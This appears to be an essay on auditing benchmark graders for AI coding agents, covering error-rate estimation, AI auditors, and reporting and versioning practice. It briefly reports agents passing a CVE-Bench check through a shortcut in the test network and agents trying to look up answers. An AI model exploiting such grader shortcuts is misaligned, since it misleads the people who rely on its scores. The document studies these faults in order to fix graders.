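A large collection of wrong programs can make weak tests look good, because most of the programs share a few obvious mistakes. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) choose a smaller and more varied set. Suppose a problem has three tests, and write 1 where a wrong program fails a test and 0 where it passes. Three wrong programs have the patterns 001, 011 and 010. Since 011 is the sum of the other two, only two patterns are independent, so the table of patterns has a rank of two. The method keeps as many programs as the rank and looks for the set whose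 failures overlap least. Here it would keep 001 and 010, which have no failed test in common.

Luo and colleagues reduced an archive of contest submissions to 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. The best automatic test generators they tried caught only about 60 percent of them. That figure doesn't show how much wrong work such tests accept in practice, because the researchers had removed programs that failed more than 80 percent of the official tests. The method also relies on the official tests to identify wrong programs, so the set can't include mistakes that those tests never catch. Developers of an engineering benchmark with weak tests therefore need wrong solutions from another source, such as patches that passed the tests but that maintainers refused to merge.

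People can write tests that catch wrong solutions automatically generated tests miss. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected at least five correct and 20 incorrect human solutions for each of a set of contest problems. Automatically generated tests rejected 89.9 percent of the incorrect solutions. The researchers then recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests against the rest, and the final tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one. But the competitors wrote their tests to defeat those particular solutions, so the perfect result doesn't show how many other wrong solutions would still pass. Measuring that would require a new set of wrong solutions.

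### Which failures to read first

Reviewers can't read every failed run, so they should start with the tasks where the grader is most likely to be at fault. A task that every model fails may be very hard, or its tests may require something that nobody could guess. A task that weaker models pass and stronger ones fail is also suspicious. The stronger models may have failed because they followed the prompt more closely than the tests allow. With only a few runs per model, though, the pattern could also be chance.

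Unusual successes need reading too. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. During trial runs, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed the check for one type of attack, and traced this to a shortcut in the test network. Another check searched the database's log for a certain command without confirming that the database had run it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. CVE-Bench is the best evidence that the checklist is useful during development, because the researchers measured the scores before and after each repair.

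Reading runs also doesn't have to take much work. The *UserSWE* (2026) team, whose benchmark has agents work with a simulated user, reads agents' runs after each batch and adds a rule for every new kind of problem, which takes about one person-day. An AI agent then applies the rules to all the runs. A problem in a run doesn't always make its score untrustworthy. For example, if an agent tries to look up the answer and fails, the run is flagged but its score still counts.

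### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Suppose reviewers draw 60 rejected submissions at random and find that 12 were correct. Then 20 percent of the sampled rejections were mistaken. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 32 percent for the share of all rejections that were mistaken.

This share, f, differs from the rejection rate r. The first is the share of *rejected* submissions that are correct, and the second is the share of *correct* submissions that the grader rejects. To convert one into the other, the reviewers also need the pass rate s and the precision p, which they can estimate by reviewing a random sample of passing submissions. Then

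r = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + ps].

The numerator is the correct work that failed, and the denominator is all the correct work. With f at 20 percent and p at 90 percent, 1,000 submissions from each of two models would divide as follows:

| | Model with a 70% pass rate | Model with a 20% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected submissions | 300 | 800 |
| Correct work among them | 60 | 160 |
| Correct work among the passes | 630 | 180 |
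| Rejection rate r | 60/690 = 8.7% | 160/340 = 47% |
| True success rate | 69% | 34% |

The same 20 percent is a fairly mild problem for the first model and a very serious one for the second. For the first model, applying the formula to the interval for f gives a range for r of about 5 to 13 percent, before accounting for uncertainty about p.

The interval assumes that the 60 rejections are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same few tasks. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents hide bugs for one another to find, shows how much this can matter. Bugs written by one agent, Nemotron-3-Ultra, defeated its opponents in 10 of 70 attempts, but nine of those wins came from a single task. Treating the attempts as independent would give an interval of about 8 to 24 percent. Minn and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead and got 0 to 45 percent.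 Reviewers should therefore spread their sample over many tasks and calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks.

They should also mix passing and failing submissions and hide the grader's verdicts, so that a recorded failure doesn't prompt them to look for a fault. Some cases will remain undecided because the prompt is too vague. If six of the 60 were undecided, in addition to the 12 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 20 to 30 percent, before accounting for sampling error.

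### AI auditors and human reviewers

Careful human review is not enough by itself. According to the forum post *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2. The audit in *Benchmarks as Software*, which combined automated checks with a language model as judge, still found that about a third of the tasks needed repair.

AI auditors are cheap enough to run on every task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran one on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of all tasks and in 14.1 percent of coding tasks. People reviewed 56 of these reports and judged 73 percent to be right and another 18 percent partly right. The auditor missed 7 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently repaired.

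An auditor finds more faults if it can read the agents' runs as well as the task. Across several benchmarks, an audit of the task files alone flagged only about half of the major faults that the same auditor reported after reading the runs. Wang and colleagues also found that removing flagged tasks raised average scores by almost 10 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. That rise doesn't prove the removed tasks were unfair, because removing difficult but fair tasks would raise scores too.

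Different models notice different faults. Tu and colleagues gave five models 50 biology tasks for which experts had already made 24 corrections. The best single model found 13 of the corrected faults, and the five together found 20, for less than $15 in total. They also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor. Reviewing all the findings that didn't match an expert's correction took less than an hour.

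The experts and the models missed different problems. In one task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the prompt never mentioned. All five models noticed, but the experts hadn't corrected it, perhaps because they knew a good scientific reason for leaving the samples out. But none of the models spotted an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio", which an expert had clarified. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers were more likely than the AI agents to find several faults in a single task, and they more often objected that the tests checked too little. A good division of labour is for models to search every task and for people to decide the disputed cases, forming their own view before they read the model's argument.

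An auditor that writes new tests can also create new errors. Yao and colleagues had one agent write tests for suspected faults in passing submissions. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4 percent of 4,487 passing submissions were wrong, though that figure depends on a language model's reading of each prompt. As a shortcut, the researchers then ran each new test on every submission for the same task, without reviewing each failure. On three benchmarks, this method rejected 1,863 submissions, but the full audit agreed with only 49 percent of those rejections. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague prompts, which allow one debatable test to fail many submissions.

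Checking a grader against several correct solutions is safer than using only one. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes agents that look for gaps in the official tests of programming contests. A finding counts only if independent accepted solutions agree on the right output and a separate program confirms that the input obeys the problem's rules. The agents' own tests caught nearly all the submissions that the official tests had rejected, falling short by at most 1.7 points, compared with 10.9 points for random inputs. Most engineering benchmarks have only one reference solution per task, which is another reason to pay engineers to write more.

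### What to publish beside a score

A single pass rate hides how much the result depends on the grader, so developers should report pass rates at several levels of strictness. In Yao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 51.4 percent of its runs under SWE-Bench Pro's own tests, and 36.4 percent after an audit removed passing runs that broke a requirement. The audit didn't cover failed runs, so the lower figure still leaves out any correct work the tests rejected. A third figure, from tests relaxed to accept other valid solutions, would show how much correct work that was.

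The developers should report estimates of both error rates alongside these scores, with the sample sizes and intervals. For the first model in the table above, they could report a pass rate of 70 percent and an estimated true success rate of 69 percent, with a range of about 67 to 73 from the review of rejections. They should also publish some of the failures they reviewed, including the submission, the check it failed and the reviewer's reasons, so that readers can judge whether they agree with the verdict.

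Each task also needs a reference solution or, better, a successful attempt from the prompt alone. Minn and colleagues automate this check. After an agent hides a bug, a new session of the same agent, with no memory of the first, has to find and repair it. When they repeated this test three times on 44 accepted tasks, the agents succeeded every time on about 80 percent and failed every time on only one. The method rules out most impossible tasks, but it also excludes any bug that the agent hides and can't find again. A new session of the same model may also make the same arbitrary choices as the first, so its success doesn't show that the tests are fair to other models.

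Finally, a benchmark needs version numbers and a record of every change, as software does. Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 produced version 2.1, on which the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points while their order barely changed. A new model scored on 2.1 could therefore seem better than an old model scored on 2.0 even if it is no better. Graders can also become inaccurate without anyone editing them. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. This made one agent's score on that section 28 points too low.

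### Openness and contamination

Publishing prompts, tests and solutions lets outsiders find faults, but future models may then train on the answers. Zhu and colleagues' checklist asks for both open data and protection against contamination, two goals that conflict. Complete secrecy is a poor solution. Outsiders could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only because those tasks were public.

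Minn and colleagues have agents write new tasks for each tournament, so the answers can't be in older training data. But nobody outside has had a chance to review these tasks before they count, so only the automatic checks can catch flawed ones.

For a fixed benchmark, the developers could split the tasks at random, publish one part in full and keep the other private. They would check both parts the same way, have an independent reviewer examine the private part, and publish the error rates for that part. If a model then did much better on the public tasks, contamination would be a likely reason. When the developers retire the private tasks, they can publish them so that others can check the old scores.

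Fair tests also make openness less risky, because a leaked test file then reveals little that isn't already in the prompt, although a leaked solution still gives away the answer.
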